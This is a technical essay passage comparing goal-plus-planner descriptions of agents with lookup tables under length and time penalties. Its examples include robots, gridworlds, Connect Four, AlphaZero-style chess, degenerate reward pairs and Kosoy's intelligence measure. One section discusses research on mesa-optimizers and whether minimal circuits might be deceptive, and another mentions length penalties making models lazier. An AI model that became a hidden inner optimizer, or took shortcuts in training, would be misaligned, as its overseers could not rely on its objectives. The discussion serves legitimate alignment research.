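If λAT is more than log₂ A, the bracket is negative, and adding cells only makes things worse for the goal. So the planner has to satisfy λAT < log₂ A, and then there must also be enough cells to make up for m. At λ = 10^−7 these planners compare as follows:

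| Behavior and planner | Steps per entry | Horizons where the goal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, exhaustive search | 4^T | None |
| Policy over bump histories, backward induction | 4^T | 9 to 12 |
| Policy over cells, value iteration | 4T | 16 to about 5 million |
| Policy over cells, breadth-first search | 4 | 16 and up |

At a rate of one bit per hundred steps, value iteration beats the lookup table only from T = 20 to T = 43, and at rates above one bit per 80 steps it never does. Breadth-first search beats the table with no upper limit on T, as long as each step adds less than about half a bit. Both methods find the same policy on this field, and the choice between them hardly mattered under Kt.

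Tic-tac-toe shows how much efficient programming matters when the time penalty is linear. Minimax over the full game tree takes about 10,000 steps per position, and the goal beats the full table of 17,400 bits up to a penalty of about 3 · 10^−4 bits per step. If minimax stores each position's value the first time it comes up, it takes about a hundredth as many steps. This saves less than 7 bits under Kt, but it lets the goal beat the table at linear penalties a hundred times higher.

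So a goal beats a lookup table only when a planner can work out the actions almost as quickly as a machine can read them from the table, as with getting out of a maze or reaching a charger on a known map. "It wants to win at chess" loses to the table if the planner has to search the whole game. A faster planner may change that, but its code and any stored rules of thumb count toward m, and it has to produce the moves that the system really makes.

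### Is there a right price?

The main argument for a linear charge is that computers use time and energy in proportion to the steps they take. The bump robot's 30-step planner scored better than the table under Kt, even though no machine could run it to the end. With a linear charge at λ = 10^−7, its total is about 10^20 bits, which is a better guide to whether anyone should use it. Speed also matters to whoever builds or breeds a system. A robot that plans too slowly to avoid the stairs won't stay on the market for long, so a description that needs a very slow planner is a poor guess about how the system works inside.

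Another argument for circuit size comes from *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023), which studies a predictor that always uses the smallest circuit consistent with the symbols so far. If some circuit with g gates computes the whole string, the predictor makes at most g errors, because each error forces it to use a circuit with at least one more gate. (Cases where equally small circuits disagree don't count as errors.) Circuits also need no universal computer and always finish. But Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that circuit size and KT don't capture quite the same idea, since the known bounds between them are loose.

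The drawback is that somebody has to set λ. Universal search gives a reason for Kt to trade one bit against one doubling, but there is no comparable reason for choosing how many steps should count as one bit. Small changes also matter. If each branch of the bump robot's tree takes ten steps instead of one, the window at λ = 10^−7 disappears. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and λ falls to match, the window reaches T = 13, and a goal that used to lose to the table now beats it by almost 10,000 bits, though it would be odd to say that the robot has changed.

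Changing the hardware can reverse the result even when λ stays the same. On one processor at λ = 1, value iteration over the 545 cells within 16 moves of the charger brings the goal's total to almost 36,000 bits. If every cell has its own processor and only elapsed time counts, the total falls to 1,064 bits, less than the table's 1,090 bits. The total would fall less if we counted energy instead, because the processors together still do all the work.

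These objections are serious if the question is whether a system has a goal, but they matter much less if the question is whether a goal is worth using as a description. Someone asking the second question has a particular computer and can find out what resources a step uses on it.

### Length and time penalties in training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied similar reasoning to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for a model that itself searches for whatever scores well on some objective. They hypothesized that penalizing description length favors such models, while penalizing running time disfavors them.

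To illustrate selection for short programs, they imagined training on a single long maze. A list of its turns is long but a general path-finding routine is short, so this selection might produce a routine that solves every maze. A penalty on time would instead favor working out useful rules during training, so that the model has less searching to do when it runs. They added a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

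A toy model in the same paper has N situations that each need a different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, and producing a model that does x bits of its own search uses up f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over all the situations, so each one gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose f(x) = 100x. Then search inside the model beats the lookup table once there are more than 100 situations. The break-even horizon is similar, because there too the goal beat the table only when there were enough different situations.

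The hypothesis about time doesn't specify how fast the penalty grows with running time, and the bump robot example suggests that it should. A logarithmic penalty, like the one in Kt, hardly discourages search, but a linear penalty can rule out a tree search while barely affecting breadth-first search.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a later essay, gives a reason, though not a proof, to doubt the conjecture about circuits. The smallest circuit for a few problems is probably a lookup table, but the table grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time for each. With enough problems, the smallest circuit might have to contain a search for good policies. A commenter replied, also without proof, that in a predictable environment the table needs only the best sequence of actions, not a full policy, and expected the fastest solution to larger problems to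 be a set of very good heuristics rather than a search.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes an exception for environments such as randomized mazes, which have no shortcuts to exploit. Search needs little or no extra computation there, so a preference for simplicity could determine whether gradient descent selects for it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a trained network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has three layers, makes three passes through them per move, and has no built-in planner or model of the game. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity where the agent would later step and push boxes, and changing that activity changed what the agent did. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from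 the targets, with many parts developing at once, and extra computation before moving improved play.

So a tight limit on time per move did not prevent planning, at least in this game. The agent learned a parallel method that fits within the limit. But it gained nothing by using fewer than three passes, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty proportional to time.

Language models that reason in writing come closer to such a test. In the simplest scheme that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 − γl for a correct answer of l tokens (word fragments) and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for running time is therefore linear, at γ per token, but the network's size is fixed, so its description length doesn't affect the reward. Suppose γ is 10^−4 and thinking for 5,000 tokens instead of 2,000 raises a model's success rate from 60% to 70%. Its average reward falls from 0.48 to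 0.35, so training favors the shorter, less accurate reasoning.

*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding the length penalty to the reward often makes models worse, partly because the penalty doesn't fit the difficulty of the problem. Developers have been moving away from penalizing length at a constant rate. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, lists one penalty that is milder for long answers, which is a step from a linear penalty toward a logarithmic one, and another that changes with the model's accuracy.

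The side effects of length penalties look modest so far. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, an experiment on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, a length penalty on correct math answers made laziness and shortcuts more common, but the experimenters found nothing critically bad. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several ways of controlling length on two models with under 2 billion parameters. They found that length penalties may hinder a model from learning to reason, while well-tuned length control can make a model more efficient if it already reasons well. This fits the 2019 hypothesis only loosely, because written reasoning need not be a search for the best action. If planning behaves the same way, the point in training when the time penalty begins could matter as much as its size.

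## Scoring published cases: gridworld paths, Connect Four and a chess network

The robots so far had sizes invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Published work gives figures for three other systems: paths on a small grid, a complete solution of Connect Four, and a hypothetical chess network that resembles a real one. None of the published totals includes a term for running time, so every total below that has one is a new calculation from the published figures.

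### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues built a simulator in which a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four colored balloons. The experimenters can steer it along any path. They then use two descriptions to predict each move from the moves before it.

The *device* description uses only the last move and the kind of cell in front, which gives the 24 situations mentioned earlier. It starts without a table and builds one as the triangle moves. In a new situation, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the triangle has been in a situation k times and made the same move every time, that move has probability (k + 1)/(k + 4) the next time.

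The *agent* description has four possible goals, one for each balloon, each with probability 1/4. For each goal, a planner computes the best moves from every cell. The description then predicts that the triangle will make a best move, apart from errors at an unknown rate, and averages over all possible rates.

The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the whole path, so lower is better. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The device description scores 5.7 nats on ten identical reactions in one situation, compared with 13.9 for guessing. The agent description scores 4.4 nats on a 20-step path that always takes the only best move. That total is ln 4 for the choice of balloon plus ln 21 for the unknown error rate. Each step where two moves are equally good adds 0.7 nats.

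Both descriptions start with equal odds, so a lead of L nats makes the odds e^L to 1. These are the published scores, with the leads converted to bits:

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 28.1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 9.9 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 16.6 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 36.7 |
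| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 49.3 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 3.6 |

Blind guessing scores ln 4 nats per move, where lower is better. On the 25 moves of the circling path, guessing scores 34.7 nats and the agent description does worse. The slow route takes 66 moves where 36 would have been enough. Guessing scores 91.5 nats on it, so neither description explains this path well, although the agent description is clearly ahead. On the 100 random moves, guessing scores 138.6 nats and beats both descriptions, so the 12 to 1 odds in favor of a device mean only that the device description is less bad than the agent description.

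The score for the switching path depends on including goals that can change. The triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns toward another, so the agent description gives a change of goal at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1). Without this allowance, the agent's score is 92.14 and the device leads by 27.7 nats. Allowing the goal to change improves the agent's score by 62 nats, which is more than any difference between agent and device in the table.

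### Who pays for the planning?

These scores do not count the planner's running time. Orseau and colleagues discuss what would happen if running time counted against devices but not against agents.

Suppose first that there is no penalty for running time, and that the devices include every computable program, weighted by its length. Some of these programs contain a planner, so the agent description can never lead by much more than the length of that planner's code, which is the main part of what earlier sections called m. The speed prior, however, also penalizes a device that contains a planner for the time it spends planning, so the agent description can lead by more. If agents still have no penalty for planning time, the paper warns, everything may look like an agent. To counter this, it counts the length of the goal twice, giving a goal u of ℓ(u) bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)).

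Whether that is enough depends on which speed prior applies to the devices. For example, a 100-bit device program that runs for a million steps scores 100 + 20 = 120 bits under S_Kt. A 105-bit goal that rewards exactly the moves this program makes has a lower score and wins, which is the problem that worried Orseau and colleagues. Counting the goal's length twice raises its score to 210 bits, so the device wins, as it should. But S_Fast already counts the device's length twice, which raises the device's score to 220 bits, so the goal wins again.

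The remedy also doesn't depend on how long the planning takes. On the grid, naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits, so counting those bits twice adds 2 bits to the agent's total. The remedy would not change any verdict in the table.

It seems simpler to charge both sides for their time. Under Kt, the agent then keeps its lead as long as

planning time / device time < e^(device score − agent score)

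The planner can take up to about 940 times as long as the device on the straight path, about 98,000 times as long on the slow route and about 7 × 10^14 times as long on the switching path before the agent loses its advantage. With a time weight of 1/2 these limits are squared, so the planner for the straight path could take 890,000 times as long as the device. The device still scores better on the other three paths, since counting a slower planner's time can't improve the agent's score.

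How slow is the planner? Suppose the grid has 400 cells, the straight path has 20 moves, and the device description needs ten steps to predict each one, or 200 in total. Value iteration with 40 sweeps takes 400 · 4 · 40 = 64,000 steps for one balloon, which is 320 times as long. The straight path is still an agent's. If the program solves all four balloons before it makes a prediction, the ratio is 1,280 and the path goes to the device. Breadth-first search brings the ratio for all four down to 32, and the agent wins again. So even under a logarithmic charge, the choice of algorithm can settle a case as close as this one. The slow route and the switching path are safe under any of these planners. (The switching model averages over 50 error rates, but that adds less than 4 nats.)

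The agent scores leave out the planner's code, which matters more than its running time. If the code took 1,000 bits, it would outweigh every lead in the table. The leads would add up to that much only after about 100 straight paths, or 20 paths with a switch, and it would take still more paths if the device description reused information from earlier ones.

### Connect Four

Gridworld paths are so short that small scoring choices can reverse the result. A solved board game provides far more behavior for the goal to explain.

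In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with 7 columns and 6 rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, determined whether each of the 4,531,985,219,092 positions reachable in play is won, drawn or lost. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes.

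The solver applies minimax to whole sets of positions at once. It first generates all positions after one move, then two, and so on up to the full board. Then it works backward and sorts them into won, drawn and lost. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board in which many positions share the same questions.

The sharing reduces Böck's table to 7.2 × 10^11 bits, about a tenth of the roughly 7.2 × 10^12 bits that a plain list would take at log₂ 3 bits per position. The table is therefore harder for the goal to beat than the plain lists in earlier examples.

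The goal-plus-planner description is the solver itself, with the rules of the game as free information. At 3.5 billion steps per second, 47 hours come to about 6 × 10^14 steps, which adds 49 bits under Kt. Even if the code takes 100 kilobytes, the totals are:

- The table costs 7.2 × 10^11 bits, plus 39 bits for reading it out.
- The goal and solver cost 800,000 bits, plus 49 bits for the computation.

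The goal's total is about a millionth of the lookup table's. The ten extra bits for time would change the result only at a time weight above 70 billion, so the goal scores lower than the table under K, S_Fast and Kt.

A linear charge can reverse this. The table and the goal cost the same when

λ = (7.2 × 10^11) / (6 × 10^14) ≈ 0.0012

or one bit for every 830 steps. At higher prices the table wins, and at lower ones the goal does. At the λ of 10^−7 used earlier, the computation costs about 59 million bits, and the goal wins easily.

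The flip point depends heavily on the solver. Böck cites an earlier method that would have needed an estimated 93 days to produce the same solution. If its machine was equally fast, Kt would add less than 6 bits for the extra time. Under a linear charge, the goal would lose to the table at one bit per 39,000 steps instead of one per 830. Neither charge counts memory, which was the obstacle in practice. Böck's solver needed 128 gigabytes, more than the size of the table it produced.

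### Smaller tables and single positions

Few observers want a value for all 4.5 trillion positions. Many arise only after both players make mistakes, so someone describing a perfect player can leave them out.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, counts the positions that can arise when one player always makes a fixed best move and the other plays anything. A table that covers both the games where the first player is the perfect one and those where the second is needs 342 million positions. Each position takes log₂ 7 bits to store the choice of column, so the table takes at most 9.6 × 10^8 bits, or 120 megabytes. The positions need no labels because a program can list them in the order in which play reaches them.

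The goal still scores better than the lookup table under Kt, by a factor of about 1,200. But if the planner runs for the full 47 hours, a linear runtime penalty of one bit per 620,000 steps is now enough to reverse the result. Leaving out positions that a perfect player never meets has lowered this threshold by a factor of about 750, even though the player's moves in actual games are the same.

The goal "win if possible, otherwise draw" also leaves many moves undetermined, because several columns may be equally good. Takizawa breaks ties by preferring the column nearest the center, then the one further left, which takes only a line of code.

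Search alone may be enough to find the value of a single position. Without the table, Böck needed 128 seconds, or about 4.5 × 10^11 steps, to establish that the first player wins by starting in the center. A mixed description is faster. In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp describes a program that plays perfectly by combining search with a database of all positions after eight moves. The compressed database takes up 12 kilobytes and lets the program evaluate any position within seconds.

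| Description | Bits stored | Steps for one position |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 7.2 × 10^11 | About 100 |
| Search alone | 800,000 | 4.5 × 10^11 for the opening |
| Search with 12-kilobyte database | 900,000 | About 10^10 |

If Kt counted the time for one answer, the database would raise the total, because it takes almost 100,000 bits and saves only 5 or 6 bits of running time. Under KT, search alone is roughly level with the table, given how much that measure depends on the machine. Adding the database brings the total down to about 10^10 bits, about a seventieth of the table's. For the robot with the bump sensor, the table won under KT.

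With enough use, the table has the lower total. At λ = 10^−7, each search with the database adds about 1,000 bits, so this happens after some 720 million positions.

### A chess network that took a year to train

The third case comes from a comment under Campolo's essay *Goals and short descriptions*. The commenter imagines a chess program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess by playing against itself. A 100-byte reward calculator checks for checkmate. The 50,000-byte training code runs for a year and produces a billion-byte neural network, which then plays. Is this player's complexity 100 bytes, 50,000 bytes or a billion bytes?

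K includes only the training code, so it is about 50,000 bytes. The commenter was asking instead about the complexity of the algorithm that runs during play. That algorithm is the network, which maps the board directly to a move.

Adding the running time quantifies this disagreement. A machine that runs a billion steps per second completes 3 × 10^16 steps in a year. The real AlphaZero used far more. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours and 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At that pace, the whole run took about 9 hours on 5,064 of Google's specialized chips. If each chip performed 10^14 operations per second, the total is about 2 × 10^22 operations.

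| Description | Length in bits | Steps before it can play | Total under Kt | Total at λ = 10^−7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored network | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Goal and training code, one machine for a year | 400,800 | 3 × 10^16 | 400,855 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Goal and training code, AlphaZero's computing | 400,800 | 2 × 10^22 | 400,874 | 2 × 10^15 |

Kt, like K, favors the description that contains the goal. That description is about 20,000 times shorter than the network, and a year of computing adds only 55 bits, or 7 bytes. If the penalty for time is linear instead, the result flips at one bit per 4 million steps when one machine does the training, and at one bit per 2 trillion steps with AlphaZero's computing. A rate that still favors the goal in the first case can rule it out completely in the second.

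If both programs have to print a move for every possible chess position, even the 55 bits disappear, because the programs spend almost all their time running the same network on an enormous number of boards. One extra year at the start hardly changes the logarithm of the total time, though the linear penalty for the training stays the same.

The commenter also notes that a searching player can be turned into a network by training on a googol (10^100) of the player's answers, and that K doesn't include the computation this takes. Kt does, but it adds only the logarithm of the computation time, and the base-2 logarithm of a googol is about 332 bits.

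### What the 100 bytes describe

The goal by itself is much shorter than the training code, and minimax could do the planning while adding little to Kt. But the resulting program would describe a perfect player, and the network makes mistakes.

Minimax would also often fail to predict the network's good moves. Silver and colleagues note that chess is believed to be a draw with best play. In a drawn position, minimax scores every move that keeps the draw equally, while the network ranks some of them clearly above others.

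A short planner that predicts only some of the moves can still be useful if the description also stores corrections, much as the agent descriptions on the grid allowed for errors. Suppose that a goal and planner of 10,000 bits pick the network's move half the time, and that a typical position has 31 legal moves. Storing a move directly takes log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits. With the planner's help it takes 1 bit to record whether the prediction was right and, half the time, another 4.9 bits to record the real move, which averages 3.45 bits. Leaving aside the small charges for time, the shortest description under Kt then depends on how many moves the observer wants to describe:

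- up to about 6,700 moves, a plain list;
- from there to about 113,000 moves, the short planner with corrections;
- beyond that, the training code, which reproduces every move exactly.

If a linear penalty excludes the training code, the stored network becomes the better description only after about 2.3 billion moves. An observer who has seen a few thousand games therefore has good reason to say "it wants to win" and accept many wrong predictions.

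Most of the 400,800 bits are for the learning algorithm, which an observer can reuse. Silver and colleagues applied AlphaZero to chess, shogi and Go with the same network architecture and nearly identical settings, training a separate network for each game. If the hypothetical training code is equally general, describing three players takes 400,000 bits for the code plus 800 bits for each goal, not counting the rules of the games, while storing three networks takes 24 billion bits.

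### Between the training code and the network

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero's rules and algorithm are simple to describe, so by information theory's usual measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though it fills megabytes and plays better than any human. They resolve this puzzle by limiting the observer's computing time. Among all programs that finish within T steps, they pick the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. They call the length of that program *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure an observer can extract in that time.

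A fixed limit of T steps ignores differences in running time up to T and excludes any program that takes longer. For the hypothetical chess player, an observer with less than a year of computing has to store the network or another fast program. With more than a year, 400,800 bits are enough, so the length drops as the limit rises. Finzi and colleagues expect the opposite in typical data, where more computing reveals more structure, but they also report an exception.

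The way Finzi and colleagues measure a network suggests a description that the commenter left out. They encode the training run rather than the weights, because storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them. A "student" network learns from examples drawn from a series of "teacher" networks, and encoding each example takes only about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Anyone with this encoding can replay the student's training and get the same network without repeating the work that produced the teachers.

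Replaying a stored record of AlphaZero's training would skip the self-play games. Of its 5,064 chips, 5,000 only generated these games, and the other 64 trained the network. Suppose that the replay takes 1% of the full computation. Under Kt this saves less than 7 bits, so the record would never be worth its length. Under a linear charge with λ = 10^−12, it can be. The full computation then adds about 2 × 10^10 bits, more than the 8 × 10^9 bits needed to store the network. The replay adds only about 2 × 10^8 bits, so its total is lower than either if the record is less than about 97% of the network's size.

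The replay doesn't need the reward calculator. AlphaZero's training uses the result of each game to adjust the network, but the record already contains the information the network needs from those results. Under weightings of program length and running time that give the replay the lowest score of the three, the best description of the chess player includes a learning algorithm and a long list of training examples, but doesn't include checkmate as a goal.

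## Testing the verdict against rival goals

On a field of 5,101 cells, all within 50 moves of a charger, a table of the robot's moves comes to 10,214 bits under Kt. The goal of reaching the charger, together with value iteration, comes to about 1,020. If the field has enough mud that no simple rule reproduces the robot's routes, the goal has a large lead, but only over the table. A different goal with a different planner might produce exactly the same moves and be just as short.

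### Three pairs that fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem for an AI system that tries to work out what a person wants by watching them. They describe the person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every move in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The system knows the person's whole policy from the start, so watching for longer can't help.

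Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. This is a problem for an assistant that has to act on the person's reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function.

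The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. But three very odd pairs are always among the simplest:

- **Zero reward.** The planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The robot wants nothing and just happens to drive this way.
- **Copied reward.** Each move that π makes earns 1 and every other move earns 0. A greedy planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. The robot wants to make exactly the moves that it makes.
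- **Negated copy.** Each move that π makes earns −1, and the planner picks the move with the lowest reward. The robot hates all its moves and always chooses the worst one.

These are *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the policy only because one half contains a copy of it. The copy can be a table or the shortest program for the policy, even if that program is value iteration with the charger as its goal. If packaging this program as one of the three pairs takes 30 bits, each pair comes to about 1,050 bits and beats the table by more than 9,000 bits. On the field without mud, the pairs would beat the table from T = 16, just as the goal does.

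The general proof works the same way, starting from the shortest pair compatible with the policy. Running that pair gives the policy, and a few standard operations, such as adding a zero reward or writing the loop that picks the best move, turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions never lengthen a pair by more than c bits. In such a language, no compatible pair is more than c bits shorter than a degenerate one. They concede that the theorem does not apply to some contrived languages.

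Shah uses a similar construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. An action gets utility 1 if the policy takes it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Any policy maximizes expected utility under the function built from it this way.

Another rival negates both the planner and the reward instead of copying the policy. If p and R produce the robot's moves, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. On this reading, the robot wants to stay away from the charger and consistently fails. The lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. In value iteration, the two pairs have the same code, with no extra minus sign, because the number stored in each cell can be called either a cost that the robot keeps low or a reward that it keeps failing to collect.

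Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, any pair we would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. One of their examples is anchoring, where the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who splits this behavior into wants and mistakes has to decide how much of each price was a mistake, and the behavior alone doesn't settle that.

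This is the weaker half of their argument. A critic pointed out that a complicated planner-reward pair may be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy, in which case the degenerate pairs would contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer. Their reasoning would also count against physics, since one can put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, while splitting a known policy into a planner and a reward is a separate step.

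The critic may well be right about the robot on the muddy field. The goal of reaching the charger, combined with value iteration, could give the shortest program, with the degenerate pairs about 30 bits longer. But 30 bits is less than the constant usually allowed for switching between universal machines, and the sign of the reward is still undetermined.

### Copies that run fast

A charge for running time looks as if it might remove the copied reward. The greedy planner compares four moves, and to find the reward for each it has to run the robot's policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this in an appendix. For programs α_p and α_R that compute the planner and the reward, they define

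Kt(p, R) = min { |α_p| + |α_R| + log t }

where t is the time that the planner's program takes when it calls the reward's program as needed. Their version of KT adds t itself.

Under Kt, running the policy four times instead of once adds only 2 bits. Under a linear charge it can matter a great deal. For the bump robot at T = 12 and λ = 10^−7, one search adds 6,872 bits. Four searches would add 27,488, far more than the table's total of 8,190. So the appendix gives the copied pair a shortcut, which has two parts:

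1. The reward program is a wrapper around the policy's program. Given a state and a move, it runs the policy on that state and returns 1 if the policy makes the same move, and 0 otherwise.
2. The planner first inspects the reward's source code. If it finds this wrapper, it takes out the policy's program, runs it once and makes that move. If not, it compares the four moves as usual.

This planner gives the same output as the ordinary greedy planner for every reward function, so it counts as the same planner. But with the copied reward, it is hardly slower than the policy itself. The shortcut requires a planner that can read the reward's code, not just evaluate it. The zero-reward pair doesn't require this access because its planner doesn't use the reward.

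Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either. A limit on the planner allows the copied reward, whose planner is little more than a loop, and a limit on the reward allows the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows a mixture that treats half of the states one way and half the other.

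These attempts fail because a goal plus a planner is itself a program for the policy. However we weight running time, the goal and planner can tie with the policy's lowest-scoring program but can't beat it by more than a constant for packaging. We can also repackage that program as a planner with zero reward. Changing w or λ may change which program scores lowest, but the rivals then change with it.

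The 9,000-bit lead over the table shows only that the policy has a short description in which the charger appears as a goal. We need a test other than Levin complexity to justify preferring that description to rivals derived from it.

### Kosoy's demand for hard work

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, g, is an attempt at such a test. She starts from the same difficulty, that every policy counts as goal-directed if it only has to be optimal for some goal and some beliefs about the environment. The goal could be to follow that very policy, or the beliefs could include a severe punishment for departing from it.

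Under Kolmogorov complexity (K), the goal and beliefs can't be much simpler than the best policy if a program can work out that policy, though this may seem a natural requirement. The instruction "do whatever is best for this goal given these beliefs" describes the policy and is only a constant longer than the goal and beliefs together. Kosoy therefore also counts the computation that the policy requires.

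In her setup, a program P runs first and prints a circuit, which then acts as the policy. At each step the circuit takes the latest observation and the current state of its memory, and gives a move and a new memory state. For a trained chess player, P is the training code and the circuit is the finished network. Kosoy counts five things:

- the length of P;
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time during play;
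- the memory used during play, meaning the larger of the circuit's depth and the logarithm of the number of memory states;
- the time that P runs;
- the memory that P needs.

The cost C is a weighted sum of the five resources, with logarithms for the two times. Each weight sets how much a resource counts relative to length, which has weight 1. Goals and environments have the same kind of cost.

A policy π has an intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and a prior ζ (a set of beliefs about the environment) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

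C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures, in bits, how far ζ is from ζ₀.

The word "every" matters because a complex policy does not raise the robot's g if a simpler one reaches the charger just as fast. On a field without mud, the rule "get in line with the charger, then go straight" might take 60 bits. If the goal itself takes 50 of the 1,000 bits for goal and planner, the robot's g for reaching the charger is at most a few dozen bits, even though the goal and planner take thousands fewer bits than the table.

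The odd rival goals all score about zero or less. With zero reward, every policy does equally well, including the extremely simple "always turn left". With the copied reward, only the robot's own policy earns the maximum, but the reward contains that policy and is about as complex. With the negated copy, the robot's policy is the worst possible, so the simplest policy does at least as well. The same is true if we suppose the robot wants to stay away from the charger.

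Kosoy can exclude the negated goals only because she assumes that a policy does well at its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires such assumptions, which they call normative and which observation can't supply, so her measure doesn't refute their result. The assumption is fairly mild, because the policy need not be perfect. A chess network that sometimes blunders still gets a high g if every policy that plays as well has high Levin complexity. But someone who systematically fails to get what they want, the case that motivated Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, gets a low g for that goal.

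A commenter doubted that the measure excludes wrappers. For any deterministic policy, one can write a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy would do. Every such policy therefore seems to pursue a reward that is only minimally more complex than the policy itself. Kosoy answered that even this is far too complex, because the goal has to be much less complex than the policy. Here the two are about equally complex, so g is about zero.

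The commenter then argued that any trick that shortens the reward also shortens the policy, since removing the wrapper recovers the policy, and asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed that it couldn't be for this kind of reward, but said that it could be for others. With the copied reward, checking four moves is enough to choose one, but "Reach the charger" gives no reward for most moves, so choosing one requires planning.

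As Kosoy writes the divergence, her definition doesn't quite prevent someone from hiding the policy in the prior, although she holds that it does. A prior can give a probability of 99.9% to an environment that punishes every departure from the policy, and leave 0.1% for ζ₀. This prior is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, away from ζ₀, however elaborate the environment is. Any sufficiently complicated policy could then get a high g. Exchanging the two priors in the formula fixes this, because such an environment then adds about as many bits as there are in its own program, which contains the policy. If the observer and the robot both start with the map, so its bits aren't counted, the problem doesn't arise.

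In a later version, Kosoy draws policies at random and defines g as −log₂ of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the observed one. She then subtracts K(U) to score the goal's plausibility. A commenter asked what happens if all policies are equally likely, and suspected that the best goal for a person might then be "act exactly like this brain".

The charger robot shows that the worry is justified. On the field of 5,101 cells without mud, 4,900 cells have two equally good moves, so about 2^4,902 of the 2^10,202 possible policies are perfect. The goal of reaching the charger has a g of 5,300 bits, or 5,250 after subtracting the goal's 50-bit length. Only one policy does exactly what the robot does, so the copied reward has a g of 10,202 bits. Subtracting the copy's length, at most 1,050 bits, leaves at least 9,152, so the copy wins. To prevent this, the random draw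 has to favor policies with low C, for example by weighting each policy by 2^(−C). The copy's g is then about equal to the C of the robot's policy, and subtracting the copy's length leaves almost nothing.

### Search time as evidence

How large can g get? To keep the calculation simple, give everyone the map, so that the divergence drops out, and let memory be free. A planner that searches for the best policy will find one that does at least as well as the robot's. The program for this policy consists of the goal and the planner. With t for the search time, it costs at most about

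C(U) + |planner| + w log₂ t

By Kosoy's definition, this has to be at least C(U) + g. Subtracting C(U) from both gives

g ≤ |planner| + w log₂ t

up to small terms. With a 950-bit planner and w = 1, the bump robot's g is at most about 980 bits at T = 10, 1,010 at T = 20 and 1,040 at T = 30. Over the same horizons, the goal's lead over the table grows from about 1,000 bits to more than two billion. A huge lead over the table therefore says little about how high g is.

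The planner's length is the same for every problem it solves, so only the search time separates hard problems from easy ones. Each doubling of the search time added one bit to the goal's total in the comparison with the lookup table, and here it raises the limit on g by one bit. Short, fast programs are less likely to match a policy that takes a long search to find, so a long search may be evidence that producing the policy took a lot of computation.

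A positive g is only possible evidence of a goal, because another program may do the same job in fewer bits. In the maze with 2,000 free choices, exhaustive search would allow a g of almost 5,000 bits, but breadth-first search finds an equally short route and lowers the limit to 972. For the combination lock with four wheels, storing the code takes about 15 bits. If describing the goal of opening the lock takes 50 bits, its g is negative, however long somebody spent trying codes.

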